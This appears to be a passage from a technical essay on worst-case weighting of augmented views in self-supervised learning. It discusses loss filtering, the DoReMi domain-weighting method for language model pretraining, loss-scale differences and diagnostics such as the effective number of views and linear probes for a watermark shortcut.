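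An outlier among views can be one corrupted crop or a whole kind of view. In the earlier example with three kinds of pair, a filter that removed the kind with the highest loss would discard the noisy pair, and the useful pair would then get the most weight. But in the other example, the watermark is missing from one of 20 kinds of pair, and an encoder that relies on the watermark has a loss of 5.55 on that kind and 0.01 on the rest. A 5% filter would remove exactly the pairs that could teach the encoder to recognise horses. The loss would then be 0.01 on every remaining kind, so the adversary could not penalise the shortcut by reweighting them.

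So a filter helps only if corrupted views have higher losses than informative ones, and in pretraining a developer has little reason to assume this. Labels would help the developer choose $\epsilon$, but even in supervised learning, Zhai and colleagues needed validation data with group labels to select their models. They tried several ways to select a model without group labels and found none satisfactory.

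### Weighting the sources of a language model's data

*DoReMi* applies worst-case weights to self-supervised pretraining, which makes it the closest of these methods to view weighting. Xie and colleagues used it to decide how much of a language model's training text should come from each *domain*, a source such as Wikipedia or GitHub.

The method has three stages. A small reference model trains on the original mixture. A second small model, the proxy, trains with GroupDRO on its excess loss over the reference, which measures how much the proxy could still learn. Finally, a much larger model trains in the ordinary way on text sampled in proportion to the proxy's average weights. Xie and colleagues set negative excess losses for individual tokens to zero before the weight update, because the GroupDRO update requires non-negative losses.

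They tested this on The Pile, which has 22 domains, using two small models with 280 million parameters each and a large one with 8 billion. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 points higher than that of the same model trained on The Pile's default mixture. It reached the default model's final accuracy after 75,000 steps, while the default model took 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the compute used to train the large one.

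Weighting domains by the proxy's raw loss, or favouring domains that were easy for the reference, gave smaller gains than using excess loss. This supports the argument that an adversary's weights should depend on what a model can still learn. When the proxy and the final model were the same size, the final model was better. At 1 billion parameters, the proxy was worse than the default model on all 22 domains, but a new model trained with the proxy's average domain weights beat the default on 19. Weights can therefore be useful even if the run that produced them goes badly, which favours learning view weights in a trial run and then fixing them. It's unclear why the proxy did worse, but Xie and colleagues suspect that scaling the losses works less well than sampling by weight.

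The weights varied with the size of the proxy model. A proxy with 280 million parameters put most weight on general web pages, while one with 1 billion put most on a different web collection, OpenWebText2. Both sets of weights improved the 8-billion-parameter model on every domain, but its average loss fell from 1.64 to 1.40 with the smaller proxy's weights and only to 1.54 with the larger proxy's.

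The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline. On the eight-domain GLaM dataset, one round of *DoReMi* gave about the same accuracy as the baseline, which weighted the domains equally. Xie and colleagues then ran a second round with a new reference model trained on the first round's weights, and it did about as well as weights that other developers had tuned on the test tasks. Part of the large gain on The Pile may therefore come from a poor default mixture.

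For views, the reference model would be an encoder trained with fixed view weights. The analogy is weakest here. A language model's loss measures how well it predicts text, which is close to what its developers want, so a reference with a low loss on a domain has probably learned something useful. A reference encoder may have a low loss only because it uses the watermark, as in the earlier example. Repeating the process, as on GLaM, might gradually produce a better reference, but only if the first round had shifted some weight towards views without the watermark.

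The losses of different views may also be on different scales. Xie and colleagues measure every domain in the same unit, the log-probability of a token, and use a reference model of the same size and design as the proxy model. By contrast, the InfoNCE loss of an encoder that guesses at random rises from 5.55 with 256 candidates to 9.01 with 8,192, and a pixel loss is in different units. An adversary comparing raw losses would give more weight to the view with more candidates.

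Subtracting a reference loss removes a constant offset but not a difference in scale. A developer could also divide the result by the amount each view's loss can fall from its starting value, but this can amplify noise. In the three-pair example, suppose the useful and noisy pairs both started at a loss of 2.4. The useful pair's loss is now 1.0 and its reference loss is 0.4, so 30% of the possible improvement remains. The noisy pair's loss is now 2.3 and its reference loss is 2.25, so 33% remains. The noisy pair therefore ranks first again, even though the encoder has almost nothing left to learn from it.

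### What to record during training

The *effective number of views* measures how concentrated the weights are. Suppose the gradients from $V$ views have independent random errors, each with variance $\sigma^2$. The error of their weighted average has variance $\sigma^2 \sum_v w_v^2$, while an equal average of $m$ views has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives

$$V_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_v w_v^2}$$

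This is the number of equally weighted views that would average out the errors as well as the actual weights do. It is $V$ when the weights are equal and 1 when one view has all the weight. The next table applies it to the three-pair example.

| Weights follow | Weighting temperature | Effective number | Pair with the most weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw loss | 1 | 1.79 | Noisy |
| Raw loss | 0.1 | 1.00 | Noisy |
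| Excess loss | 1 | 2.80 | Useful |
| Excess loss | 0.1 | 1.02 | Useful |

At the lower temperature, the effective number is almost the same whether the adversary has chosen the noisy pair or the useful one, so a low value is a reason to look at the weights but does not prove harm. For example, the published weights for The Pile give 11.7 effective domains for the default mixture and 2.6 for *DoReMi*'s, which puts 61% of the weight on general web pages. The model trained on *DoReMi*'s mixture still improved on all 22 domains, probably because text from one source helps with others. Views of one input share even more content, so an encoder may do well on a view that has little weight.

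Shared content also means that the errors are not independent. If the errors of any two views have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the weighted average is

$$\sigma^2 \Big( \rho + (1-\rho) \sum_v w_v^2 \Big)$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, three equally weighted views average out errors only as well as 1.5 independent ones. $V_{\text{eff}}$ therefore measures concentration well but overstates how much separate information the views provide.

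The effective number is worth computing both at each step and from weights averaged over many steps, because an adversary that alternates between two views has an effective number of 1 at each step but 2 from the averaged weights. If both values stay near 1, the weight has settled on one view. A developer should also record the weights throughout, because Xie and colleagues saw most of the movement in their domain weights early in training, but AutoView's failure without its self-regularising term became large only in longer runs.

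The unweighted loss on each view, measured on new inputs, shows whether the encoder is learning from the view that the adversary favours. If that view's loss stays flat while its weight grows, the view is probably noisy. Comparing the loss on views with and without a suspected shortcut can also show whether the encoder relies on it. An encoder that relies on a watermark has a low loss on views with the watermark and a high loss on views without it, and the gap should narrow as the encoder learns the subject of the image.

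Without group labels, the developer cannot tell from the losses which later tasks suffer, and so has to probe for the suspected shortcut. This requires a small labelled set, in which the developer can plant the watermark at random. The developer can then train one linear probe to predict the watermark and another to predict the subject. The subject probe matters more, because an encoder may represent the watermark clearly even if it has also learned the subject. To test whether the subject probe relies on the watermark, the developer can train it on images where each watermark goes with a subject and test it on images where the watermark is paired with a different subject.

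With 400 labelled test images, the standard error of an accuracy is at most 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to detect the large effects seen with planted shortcuts. If the developer uses these images to choose the weighting temperature or the stopping point, the final evaluation needs a separate set.
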